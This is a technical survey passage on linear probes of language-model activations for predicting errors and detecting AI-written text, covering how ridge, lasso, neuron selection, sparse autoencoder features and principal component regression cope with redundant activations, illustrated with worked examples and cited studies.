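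In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) joined BERT's activations from all 12 layers at one token into a vector of 9,216 coordinates. They trained probes on these vectors to tell human text from text by each of six generators. A probe with a penalty that sets most weights to zero selected 53 to 92 coordinates. They then replaced those coordinates with their training averages and measured the accuracy of another probe they had trained on all 9,216.

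Removing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators, and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by at most 0.06 points. Yet a small set of the selected coordinates was nearly enough by itself. Probes restricted to 45 to 62 of them reached 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the full set.

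The small losses partly reflect the type of probe. The full probe had a ridge penalty, which tends to spread weight over correlated coordinates, so deleting 1% of them changes the score little. The experiment also doesn't separate overlap within a layer from overlap between layers, because a deleted coordinate may be closely correlated with one in the next layer. Finally, the task is AI-text detection, which may be easier to do from many different activations than predicting a model's own mistakes.

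### Overlap among layers

The activations of different layers overlap because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025) report in *Hyperdimensional Probe* that adjacent layers have a correlation of about 0.9. For the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, they took the activations of 33 layers at one token and calculated the dot product of every pair. The eigenvalues of the resulting 33-by-33 matrix show how much of these activations lies along each of 33 independent patterns. Averaged over 100,000 inputs, the largest patterns had these shares.

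| Pattern | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.02 |

Five patterns account for about 94% of the total. Bronzini and colleagues use this to justify compressing the 33 layers (168,960 numbers) into one vector of 5,120 numbers. They group similar layers into five clusters, average each cluster, and add the averages. This compression reduces their probe, a neural network, from 742 million parameters to 71 million.

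These shares probably overstate the redundancy that matters to a probe. The calculation compares layers within a single input, and Bronzini and colleagues don't describe subtracting the average activation first. If every layer contained the same large vector for every input, the layers would look almost identical by this measure. But a probe can't use a constant vector to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and any differences it could use would be in the smaller patterns.

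A more informative test is to add layers to a probe and see whether its predictions improve. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* tries this with models of 7 billion parameters, using a probe's predictions to correct the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Joining the best three to five layers brought no meaningful improvement over one layer. The paper concludes that individual layers already contain most of the relevant information. The extra layers may also contain some new information, but the extra weights may add enough noise to cancel the benefit. Five layers of 4,096 coordinates need 20,480 weights for every unit the probe computes from them, and the largest training set had 10,000 questions.

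### Overlap among token positions

Nearby tokens also have similar activations, since the topic of a text and the speaker's intentions usually last for many words. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measure this similarity with autocorrelation. They subtract the average activation, scale the result so that its mean squared length is 1, and take the average dot product of activations a fixed number of tokens apart. The autocorrelation is 1 at a distance of zero and close to 0 for unrelated positions. At the input layer, it mainly measures how often a text repeats the same token.

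In Gemma 2 9B, the autocorrelation falls more slowly with distance in deeper layers. Cagnetta and Acevedo argue that deeper layers encode more abstract properties, which stay the same over longer stretches of text. They tested this on a small transformer trained on artificial sentences, for which they knew every hidden variable. In one deep layer, the variables that should persist accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured autocorrelation, depending on the distance. In real language models, removing persistent features from the activations lowered the autocorrelation, while removing a short-lived feature had no significant effect.

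The main consequence for a probe is that the number of tokens overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers of 200 tokens each and labels every token with its answer's mark. The training set has 20,000 rows but only 100 marks, and neighbouring rows have similar activations. For anything that stays constant through an answer, the effective number of examples is close to 100. Grouped cross-validation makes the test fair, but it doesn't give the probe more independent examples. The same caution applies to Carmichael's figure of 600 tokens per dimension for predicting next-token loss, although each token there has its own label.

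Overlap between positions can also help. If information about correctness persists throughout the answer, averaging the activations over its tokens, as CORAL does, preserves that information and partly cancels out fluctuations from word to word. However, *Priors in Time* (2025) finds that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations rises steadily along a text, so later tokens contain information that earlier ones lack. Averaging over an answer may therefore dilute information that is clearest at one token.

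### The weight on each principal component

Principal components make it possible to calculate exactly how overlap among coordinates affects the weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for probes that minimise squared error. They first subtract the averages from the activations and the target, so that no constant is needed. Let z be an activation's position along one principal component, w the probe's weight on that component and f the target. The fit minimises

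sum over examples of (prediction − f)² + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The prediction is the sum of w × z over all components. Squaring it produces products of different components, but these add up to zero over the sample because principal components are uncorrelated. The problem therefore splits into one small problem per component, which is to minimise

sum over examples of (w × z − f)² + λw²

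Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = (sum of z × f) / (sum of z² + λ). Dividing the top and bottom by the number of examples n turns the sums into a covariance and a variance:

w = cov / (σ_v² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance of the component with the target, and σ_v² is the component's variance. The weight on a component depends only on cov, σ_v², the penalty and n. Multiplying each component's direction by its weight and adding the results gives the weights on the original coordinates.

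With no penalty, λ is 0 and the fit is ordinary least squares. The weight becomes cov/σ_v², so a small variance makes it large. A large weight is appropriate for a component that contains real information on a small scale, but components that contain no real information also get large weights.

Suppose a component is unrelated to the target. Its covariance in the whole population is zero, but in a sample of n examples it will differ from zero by chance, typically by about σ_v × σ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σ_v² gives the typical weight:

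|w| ≈ σ_f / (σ_v × √n)

As the component's variance shrinks, its chance covariance shrinks in proportion to σ_v, but the denominator of its weight shrinks in proportion to σ_v², so the weight grows without limit. A ridge penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator at λ/n or more.

Emneby and colleagues checked how many components look like noise in practice, using Llama-2-7B's activations at the last token of a person's name to predict the person's birth year, standardised to a variance of 1. Of the 4,096 components, 3,976 had covariances with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The other 120 were outside that range, compared with about 11 expected by chance, so there is clear signal in roughly a hundred components and little sign of it in the rest. Without a penalty, the fitted probe's direction was one along which the activations had a variance of only 0.02, compared with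 25,570 along the first principal component.

Error labels pose a further difficulty because errors may be rare. Suppose wrong answers lie half a standard deviation higher than right ones along some component. The component's correlation with the label is 0.25 if half the answers are wrong, 0.15 if 10% are wrong, and 0.05 if 1% are wrong. Chance correlations in a sample of 400 are also about 0.05, so at a 1% error rate this useful component would be hard to distinguish from a useless one.

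The formula doesn't apply directly to logistic regression, which most error probes use and which has no closed-form solution for its weights. Near its solution, however, logistic regression behaves like least squares in which some examples count more than others, so the data also determine its weights poorly along directions in which the activations vary little.

### Why predictions can survive unstable weights

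A very large weight on a low-variance component need not harm predictions, because the weight multiplies a very small number. The typical weight produced by noise is σ_f/(σ_v × √n), and the typical position along the component is σ_v. Their product is σ_f/√n, which doesn't depend on σ_v. Here are the values for n = 400 and σ_f = 1.

| Standard deviation of the component | Typical noise weight | Typical effect on the score | Effect of a shift of 1 along the component |
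|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |

Each noise component therefore adds about σ_f²/n to the variance of the score, and d such components add about σ_f² × d/n. For data similar to the training data, this added variance depends on the number of components relative to the number of examples. Whether the components themselves have high or low variance makes little difference.

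A more precise estimate counts only the unexplained part of the target as a source of noise. The components are exactly uncorrelated within the training sample, so whatever some components explain about the target can't produce a chance covariance with the others. A probe that would achieve a correlation of 0.6 with unlimited data would explain 0.6² = 0.36 of a target variance of 1, leaving 0.64 as the source of the noise. With 400 examples and 40 useless components, the noise adds about 0.64 × 40/400 = 0.064 to the variance of the probe's score, and the correlation on new data drops from 0.6 to about 0.55.

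When d is a large fraction of n, the loss is worse than d/n suggests. Directions that look quiet in the training sample vary more in new data, so their inflated weights do more damage there. For normally distributed activations, standard regression theory gives these averages, where s² is the error of the best possible linear probe:

training error = s² × (1 − d/n)

error on new data ≈ s² × n/(n − d)

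The results for Llama-2-7B closely match these formulas. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, the least-squares probe had a training error of 0.067, which implies that s² is about 0.14. For the same probe fitted to only 80% of the examples, the formulas predict errors of 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on new data. Emneby and colleagues measured the same values when they split their data this way. Noise in the fitted weights can therefore explain almost all of the gap between the training error and the error on new data. The probe was still useful on new examples, since always guessing the average would have given an error of about 1.

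Least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Di Cicco set aside 20% of the 444 tasks, which left about 355 for training. The training activations can vary along at most 354 directions, so at least 2,206 of the 2,560 components have zero variance in the training sample. Their covariances are also zero, so the formula for their weights gives 0/0 and the data don't determine these weights.

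The last column of the table shows where low-variance components can make the probe unreliable. A new prompt format or subject might shift every activation by 1 along a component whose standard deviation was 0.01 in the original data. The probe's score would then move by 5, which is five standard deviations of the target. Cross-validation on the original data would not reveal this problem, because no activation there varies that much along the component. Testing whether the model itself uses such a direction requires interventions on the activations.

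### An example with two coordinates

In the following illustration, two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. There are n = 400 examples, and the target also has mean 0 and variance 1. The principal components are the shared direction, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, with variance 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, and the difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, with variance 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.

In case A, the target has a correlation of 0.6 with the shared direction and 0 with the difference. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, so the shared direction's covariance with the target is 0.6 × √1.99 × 1 = 0.846. Its least-squares weight is 0.846/1.99 = 0.425, and the difference's weight is 0. Dividing 0.425 by √2 gives a weight of 0.30 on each original coordinate.

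In case B, the target correlates at 0.6 with the difference and 0 with the shared direction. Its covariance with the difference is 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06, so the weight on the difference is 0.06/0.01 = 6. The weights on the original coordinates are 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 and −6/√2 ≈ −4.24.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of the shared direction with the target | 0.846 | 0 |
| Covariance of the difference with the target | 0 | 0.06 |
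| Correlations of x₁ and x₂ with the target | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.04 and −0.04 |
| Least-squares weights on x₁ and x₂ | 0.30 and 0.30 | 4.24 and −4.24 |
| Correlation of the score with the target | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Least squares predicts equally well in both cases because it divides by the variance, which cancels the scale of the component. But in case B, the information can only be detected by using both coordinates together. Separately, their correlations are only 0.04, less than the typical chance correlation of 0.05 for 400 examples.

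These figures assume that the sample matches the population. In a real sample for case A, the weight on the difference would not be exactly 0. The unexplained part of the target has a standard deviation of √0.64 = 0.8, so the typical noise weight is 0.8/(0.1 × 20) = 0.4. In the original coordinates, this adds 0.28 to one weight and subtracts 0.28 from the other. One sample might give weights of 0.58 and 0.02, and the next 0.02 and 0.58. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, the typical error in each weight would be only 0.04.

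A researcher might conclude from the weights in one of these samples that the probe relies on x₁ and that x₂ is irrelevant, then conclude the opposite from the next sample. Yet the score's correlation with the target falls only from 0.600 to 0.599. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its individual weights are meaningful.

Large weights can also be accurate estimates. In case B, the typical error in the weight on the difference is also 0.4, but the weight is 6, so 400 examples determine it quite well. This probe's weakness is its sensitivity to shifts. If x₁ rises by 0.5 in a new dataset and x₂ stays the same, the score rises by 0.15 in case A and by 2.12 in case B, where the rise is 3.5 times the score's standard deviation of 0.6.

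### What each method assumes

The methods for handling redundancy make different assumptions about where the useful information lies. Case B matters only if some of the directions that predict errors have low variance. The available measurements are mixed on this, and none of them uses a model's own errors as the target.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction a truth probe finds has between 0.5% and 29% of the variance across nine tasks, and less than 1.2% in five of them. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an average direction has only 0.02% of the variance. Even 0.5% is therefore well above average, though other directions may have much more.

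A direction's variance is a poor guide to how much it matters for next-token prediction. Quemy removed the variation along the two directions that hold 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer, and the model's predictions got no worse. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) kept only the eight leading components in GPT-2's middle layers, which hold about 95% of the variance, and the predictions got far worse. The same paper finds that directions chosen for their correlation with the output explain 23% more of its variation than principal components do, at every number of directions tested.

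Predicting errors is a narrower task than predicting every possible next word, so it may need far fewer directions. In GPT-2 small, Quemy predicted much of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token from six learned coordinates, but needed hundreds to preserve its full predictions. A few directions might therefore predict errors too, but they aren't necessarily the ones with the most variance.

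The table compares five methods on these assumptions. Least squares divides by variances, and linear discriminant analysis divides by the variances within each class. The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. Partial least squares chooses directions that have high covariance with the label.

| Method | What it assumes | How redundancy strains the assumption |
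|---|---|---|
| Least squares | The covariance matrix of the activations has an inverse that the sample estimates well | Quiet directions get large and unstable weights, and with fewer examples than coordinates there is no inverse |
| Linear discriminant analysis | The covariance matrix within classes has an inverse that the sample estimates well | Small differences between class means along quiet directions become large weights, even when they arise by chance |
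| Lasso | The data can identify which coordinates are useful | In case A, x₁ and x₂ are near-duplicates, so the choice between them depends on the sample |
| Principal components | Directions with high variance are the relevant ones | In case B, keeping only the first component discards all the information about the target |
| Partial least squares | Directions with high covariance with the label are the relevant ones | In case B, the shared direction's chance covariance exceeds the real covariance of 0.06 in about 40% of samples |

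## Keeping every feature or selecting a few: penalties and sparse probes

Ridge keeps every coordinate, while the lasso sets many weights to zero, and neither changes the activations. Ridge works better when information about errors is spread across many features, and the lasso works better when a few features contain most of it.

### Ridge as a filter

Compared with least squares, ridge adds λ/n to each component's variance in the formula for its weight. This multiplies the weight by a simple factor:

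ridge weight = least-squares weight × variance/(variance + λ/n)

Ridge leaves the weights on high-variance components almost unchanged and shrinks those on low-variance components nearly to zero. A component whose variance equals λ/n keeps half of its least-squares weight, one with 100 times that variance keeps 99%, and one with a hundredth of it keeps 1%.

In the earlier example with two coordinates and 400 examples, the shared direction has variance 1.99 and the difference has variance 0.01. With λ/n = 0.1, the shared direction keeps 95% of its weight and the difference keeps 9%.

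In case A, only the shared direction predicts the target, so the filter removes mostly noise. The sample that gave least-squares weights of 0.58 and 0.02 on x₁ and x₂ now gives 0.31 and 0.26. The score's correlation with the target stays at 0.60.

In case B, only the difference predicts the target, and the filter cuts its weight from 6 to 0.55. The shared direction also has a small weight by chance, which the filter barely reduces. That noise is now large relative to the signal, so the correlation on new data falls from 0.60 to about 0.49. If the difference were the only component with any weight, the filter would do no harm, because shrinking the whole score doesn't change the ranking.

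| λ/n | Weight kept: shared, difference | Case A: typical weights on x₁ and x₂ | Case B: correlation on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 100% | 0.58 and 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 99.5%, 50% | 0.44 and 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 95%, 9% | 0.31 and 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 67%, 1% | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.13 |

When λ/n is much larger than every variance, the variances hardly affect the denominator, so each weight is roughly proportional to its component's covariance with the target. For labels of 0 and 1, the probe then points roughly from one class mean to the other. This isn't the direction of greatest variance, as Emneby and colleagues point out, since a component with a huge variance gets no weight if it has no covariance with the target. In case B, however, the chance covariance of the shared direction is about as large as the real covariance of the difference, so the correlation on new data drops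 to about 0.05.

### Ridge on Llama-2-7B

On the birth-year task, where least squares overfitted badly, Emneby and colleagues also fitted a ridge probe to 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

| Probe | Training error | Error on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Ridge | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Ridge fits the training data much worse but predicts new birth years better. Its penalty was λ = 10,000, so λ/n is 1.25 for the full 8,000 prompts, and a component with a variance of 0.02 keeps less than 2% of its least-squares weight. Emneby and colleagues chose this penalty for its effect on the model's output when they edited the activations, so a penalty chosen for prediction might predict even better.

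The experiment shows that ridge can prevent severe overfitting on real activations, but it doesn't show how much ridge improves an error probe. The probe's target is birth year, a number unrelated to whether the model answers correctly, and the dataset supplies thousands of exact values. Error labels are usually fewer and noisier, which makes overfitting more likely, but the directions useful for predicting errors may also have different variances from those useful for predicting birth years.

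Ridge can also make predictions worse. Emneby and colleagues tried the same comparison on a small transformer with 64 coordinates, trained on sequences from an artificial random process. Their probes predicted the probabilities of the process's hidden states. On held-out sequences, the error was 0.00043 for least squares and 0.0049 for ridge, whose penalty was again chosen by editing activations. This resembles case B, because the low-variance directions contained information that also held for new sequences. With thousands of sequences for only 64 weights, least squares also had little noise to fit.

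### Choosing the penalty

Since the best penalty depends on where the useful information lies, researchers usually choose it by trial. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a standard procedure, fitting the model with penalties spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale and keeping the one with the lowest loss on validation data. If the best penalty is at either end of the range, the researcher can extend the range and search again.

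In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice matters for logistic probes. They used six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and six datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or hateful. For each layer, they standardised the activations, fitted probes with a range of penalties and kept the penalty with the highest validation accuracy. They then refitted the probe on the combined training and validation data.

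Gao and colleagues average the log loss over examples instead of summing it, so the same λ has a greater effect relative to the evidence as the dataset grows. When they refit on the combined data, they therefore multiply λ by the share of that data that was in the original training set, about 0.8. This keeps the penalty's weight relative to the summed loss the same.

Their baseline used a fixed λ of 1 divided by the number of training examples, which is scikit-learn's default of C = 1 under their definition of the loss. The accuracies below are each method's average over the 36 combinations of model and dataset, each at its best layer.

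| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ridge, penalty chosen on validation data | 86.6% |
| xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method | 86.4% |
| Ridge, fixed penalty (C = 1) | 83.6% |
| Difference of means | 82.7% |

Choosing the penalty therefore gained about three percentage points over the default, enough to match a much more complex method. The gain varied widely across datasets. On hateful language, accuracy with Qwen2.5-32B rose from 68.3% to 75.9%, but on true and false statements about cities, where accuracy was already about 99%, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. None of the six datasets has labels for a model's own errors, so the gain for error probes could be larger or smaller. Still, some published error probes use C = 1 without testing alternatives, and these results suggest that their accuracy may understate what a linear probe can do.

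Gao and colleagues also argue that accuracy depends mainly on the number of examples per coordinate, n/d. Their theoretical model predicted how accuracy changed as they removed training examples, with a median correlation of 0.90 over 12 settings. However, they used the penalty that gave the best agreement in each setting, which makes the match look closer. They also kept d fixed within each setting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of n/d from that of n alone.

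Validation accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing the penalty when errors are rare, because it can favour a penalty so strong that the probe never predicts an error. AUC and log loss avoid this problem, but the number of errors in the validation set still limits how precisely they can compare penalties. With 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so small differences in AUC are weak evidence that one penalty is better than another.

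### The lasso and near-duplicate features

The lasso replaces the squared weights in the penalty with their absolute sizes:

total loss = sum of squared errors + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If the features are uncorrelated with each other, each feature's weight without a penalty is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. Ridge adds λ/n to the variance. The lasso instead moves the covariance towards zero by λ/(2n), and a feature whose covariance is smaller than that in absolute value gets a weight of exactly zero.

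Suppose there are 400 examples and 4,096 useless features, all standardised and uncorrelated. Their chance covariances with a standardised target are typically about 0.05. If λ/(2n) is 0.10, about 190 of them get a nonzero weight. Raising it to 0.15 leaves only about 11, but a useful feature with a covariance of 0.25 then keeps only 40% of its least-squares weight. The lasso therefore removes noise but also shrinks the weights of the features it keeps.

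For any dataset, there is a penalty above which every lasso weight is zero. *Lasso Regularization Paths for NARMAX Models via Coordinate Descent* (2017) derives this penalty from the feature with the largest product with the target, and starts the search there. As the penalty falls, features enter the model. By default, the software in *Exact Coordinate Descent for High-Dimensional Regularized Huber Regression* (2025) takes 100 steps down to a thousandth of the starting value and begins each fit from the previous solution. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) notes that ridge would need an infinite penalty to set every weight to zero, so at any finite penalty it keeps every feature that has some covariance with the target.

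The lasso is unstable when features are near-duplicates. In case A, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99 and predict the target equally well. In one sample, their covariances with the target might be 0.603 and 0.597. With λ/(2n) = 0.1, the lasso gives x₁ a weight of 0.50 and x₂ a weight of 0. If the two covariances happen to be swapped in the next sample, the weights swap too. The lasso drops one of the features when the covariances differ by more than about 0.005, and a gap at least that large occurs in nearly 40% of samples.

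Predictions hardly change, but the selection is as unreliable as the least-squares weights were for judging which features matter. In case B the lasso can miss the information altogether. Each coordinate has a covariance of only 0.04 with the target, so both weights are zero when λ/(2n) = 0.05.

More data doesn't always help the lasso find the correct set of features. Peng Zhao and Bin Yu showed in 2006 that it can do so reliably only under what they called the irrepresentable condition, which requires that the useful features not predict any useless feature too well. To check this condition, one fits a linear regression predicting each useless feature from all the useful ones, then adds up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any whose feature has a negative weight in the true model. This sum must lie between −1 and 1 for every useless feature.

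For example, suppose the target is the sum of two uncorrelated features, and a third feature is useless once those two are known but has a correlation of 0.7 with each. The two correlations add up to 1.4, so the condition fails. The lasso then includes the third feature at every penalty that leaves any feature in the model, however many examples there are. The condition may often fail for activations because they are so redundant, but checking it directly requires already knowing which features are useful.

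The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed in 2005, adds a ridge penalty to the lasso penalty. They proved that it gives strongly correlated features similar weights, a property called the grouping effect. In the sample above, adding a ridge penalty with λ/n = 0.1 changes the weights from 0.50 and 0 to 0.27 and 0.21. The probe still drops weak features, but it tends to keep or drop near-duplicates together. The designer has to choose two penalty strengths instead of one, which is harder with few labels.

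### Selecting neurons

Selecting coordinates makes most sense when individual coordinates are meaningful. The axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, but each feed-forward layer of a transformer contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input and adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream.

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested whether a small set of neurons can predict errors in a model's own answers. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read the neurons at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. For each neuron, they subtracted the input to its nonlinear function from its output, then averaged the result separately for prompts the model answered wrongly and prompts it answered correctly. They ranked the neurons by the difference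 between these averages multiplied by the length of the neuron's fixed vector.

They ranked the neurons on 8,000 factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset, then trained new ridge probes on the selected neurons for two other datasets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions for training and 10,000 for testing, and cross-validated on 817 TruthfulQA questions. Choosing neurons on one dataset and testing them on others is a good safeguard, because a neuron that ranks high by luck on CounterFact has no advantage elsewhere.

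Selection did not help when the number of neurons matched the number of coordinates in the residual stream (about 4,000). These are the AUCs on held-out parts of CounterFact.

| Features | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

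The ranking does identify neurons with no useful information, since probes on the lowest-ranked ones performed close to chance. Yet probes on random neurons did slightly better than probes on the highest-ranked ones. One likely reason is that the method scores each neuron separately, so many of the highest-ranked neurons may contain the same information, while a random set is more varied.

The results differ for small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 neurons with 250 random sets of each size. Each random set had the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set, so the comparison tests the choice of neurons, not of layers. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and size, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets.

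On TruthfulQA, selecting neurons helped Mistral up to 64 neurons and helped Llama slightly up to 128. For Qwen, the selected neurons never did better than the random average. Either the test was too noisy, since TruthfulQA is much smaller, or the neurons found on CounterFact are less useful for errors about popular misconceptions, which TruthfulQA's questions target.

An earlier method, H-Neurons, selects neurons with a lasso penalty. According to Derogar Odolou and colleagues, it fits a logistic probe to the contributions of all neurons at the tokens of the exact answer. It therefore needs a finished answer and another call to a language model to find those tokens. *NeuroActiSep* needs only the prompt, but it has no step that removes near-duplicates.

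On TriviaQA, a linear probe on 16 selected neurons scored higher than one on the whole final residual stream, and the best results came from 256 to 512 neurons. The other features may still be useful. The researchers used C = 1 for every linear probe without standardising the features, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this can lower a large probe's score by several points. Neural-network probes on the same final residual stream reached 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 to 0.76 for the linear ones. For the networks, the researchers standardised the features and stopped training early to limit overfitting, so part of this gap may come from better regularisation. A linear probe on the whole stream with a tuned penalty would be a fairer baseline for the 16 neurons.

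On TriviaQA, output confidence predicted errors about as well as linear probes did. The lowest raw score among the answer's tokens gave AUCs of 0.749 for Qwen and 0.763 for Llama, while linear probes on about 4,000 selected neurons gave 0.742 and 0.768. For these two models, the main advantage of the linear probe is that it makes its prediction before the model answers.

### Sparse autoencoder features

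Researchers can also replace the original coordinates with learned ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large set. It is trained to use few features in each sum, and many of the features correspond to recognisable topics or kinds of word. If one of them indicated that an answer was wrong, there would be little need for a separate error probe.

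Cho and colleagues looked for such a feature in GPT-2, using a published sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and the answers supplied with TruthfulQA. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 307 features that correlated significantly with correctness. The strongest correlation was 0.238, so no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in the label. They report that linear probes explain more than 35%.

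The features associated with correct answers included ones for names and numbers, while those associated with wrong answers included ones for hedging and abstract concepts. Some of these features may therefore reflect how the benchmark's writers worded the answers rather than whether GPT-2 represents them as true.

The comparison between autoencoder features and linear probes is uneven. The features come from layer 6, the deepest layer for which Cho and colleagues had a published autoencoder, while the best probe used layer 11. Probes on GPT-2 reached an AUC of 0.704 halfway through the network and 0.772 at the end, so the difference in layers may explain part of the gap. Comparing one feature with a probe that combines 768 coordinates also favours the probe. A fairer test would fit a lasso probe to all the autoencoder features at layer 11.

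The 307 features must overlap heavily. The largest sample Cho and colleagues list for any dataset is 1,280 answers. At that size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.13 to pass their test, and a feature at that threshold explains about 1.8% of the label's variance. If the 307 features were uncorrelated, together they would explain more than 500% of the variance, but the total can't exceed 100%.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* reports a similar contrast in a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing any one of 300 autoencoder features changed the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy by only about 0.01 percentage points on average, but a regularised probe on the full activation improved both accuracy and calibration. That probe is a neural network with four hidden layers, so its success alone is not evidence that a single direction carries the signal.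 The paper also reports that linear probes did slightly better than networks with one to three hidden layers, which suggests that most of the signal is linear.

### Many weak features and one direction

Information about errors is spread over hundreds of features, but a linear probe can still read it along one direction. Suppose 100 uncorrelated, standardised features each have a correlation of 0.06 with the label. Each explains only 0.36% of the variance, but their average has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, because the weak signals add up faster than the unrelated variation. The average is a single direction with equal weight on all 100 features. If we rotated the axes so that one ran along this direction, its coordinate would contain the whole signal.

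A single direction could therefore predict errors well even if no individual neuron or autoencoder feature does. Poor prediction by individual features isn't evidence that such a direction exists, though, because a signal spread over many features could also be nonlinear or need different directions for different kinds of question.

The example also shows when selection loses information. With 400 labelled answers, chance correlations are about 0.05, so a correlation of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from chance. If a researcher keeps only features with a measured correlation above 0.10, about 21 of the 100 remain, and their average has a correlation of about 0.28 with the label. A least-squares probe on all 100 reaches about 0.50 on new answers, despite the noise in its weights. Adding thousands of useless features would reduce this advantage, since every extra weight adds noise.

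## Reducing activations with principal components

A researcher can also limit noise by giving the probe fewer weights to fit. Principal component analysis does this without discarding particular coordinates. It replaces each activation with k numbers, its positions along the k directions in which the activations vary most. Least squares on these numbers is called principal component regression. Logistic regression can replace least squares without changing the other steps.

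### From activations to components and back

The procedure has six steps.

1. Split the answers into training and test sets, keeping all answers to one question on the same side.
2. Subtract each coordinate's training mean, and perhaps divide by its training standard deviation.
3. Compute the principal components of the training activations and keep the k with the highest variance.
4. Take the dot product of each processed activation with each kept direction, which gives k numbers per answer.
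5. Fit the probe to these numbers and the training labels.
6. Multiply each direction by its weight and add the results, which gives one weight per original coordinate.

If step 2 divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, step 6 must divide each weight by the same number. For example, a weight of 0.30 on a standardised coordinate becomes 0.015 on the raw coordinate if the standard deviation is 20. The constant also changes, from b to b − w·mean, because raw activations still contain the mean. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) undoes the scaling before adding a probe's direction to a model's activations, since the model works in raw units.

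In case A of the two-coordinate example, where only the shared direction predicts the target, one component is enough. The probe then estimates a single weight, which corresponds to equal weights of 0.30 on x₁ and x₂. With 400 examples, the typical error in each of these weights is 0.02, compared with 0.28 for least squares on both coordinates.

Computing the components from all the answers before splitting leaks information about the test answers, even though the components don't depend on the labels. When there are fewer answers than coordinates, the training activations vary along only some of the possible directions, and a new activation usually lies partly outside them. If the decomposition includes the test answers, the components partly cover these extra directions and fit the test activations better than they will fit future ones. Amit Moscovich and Saharon Rosset showed in 2022 that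 such leaks can bias a cross-validation score upwards or downwards. Kazei avoids the problem by fitting both the scaling and the components on the training part of each fold.

Scaling matters because the components depend on the units. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The first component weights them equally and holds 75% of the variance. If the second coordinate's values were ten times as large, the correlation would still be 0.5, but the first component would be almost identical to that coordinate and would hold 99.3% of the variance. Standardising brings the share back to 75%, but it also enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, some of which may contain only noise, so neither standardising nor leaving the units alone is always better.

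### Useful directions with little variance

Ridge regression gradually shrinks the weights on low-variance components, whereas principal component regression keeps the full least-squares weights on the first k components and removes the rest. It therefore assumes that the removed components contain little information about the label that the kept ones lack.

In case B, this assumption fails. The shared direction has a variance of 1.99 out of a total of 2, so one component keeps 99.5% of the variance. All the information about the target is in the other 0.5%, so a probe on the first component does no better than chance.

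In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982), the statistician Ian Jolliffe warned against assuming that components with small variance are very rarely useful in regression. He thought this misconception was spreading, and he collected published examples in which such components were as important as those with large variance. One example used ten weather variables to predict the start of the monsoon, and the eighth component was among the most useful.

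### How far the method can fall behind ridge

Paramveer Dhillon, Dean Foster, Sham Kakade and Lyle Ungar later proved in *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (2013) that least squares on principal components has at most four times the risk of ridge. Risk here is the expected squared difference between the fitted score and the best possible score. This bound may seem to contradict Jolliffe.

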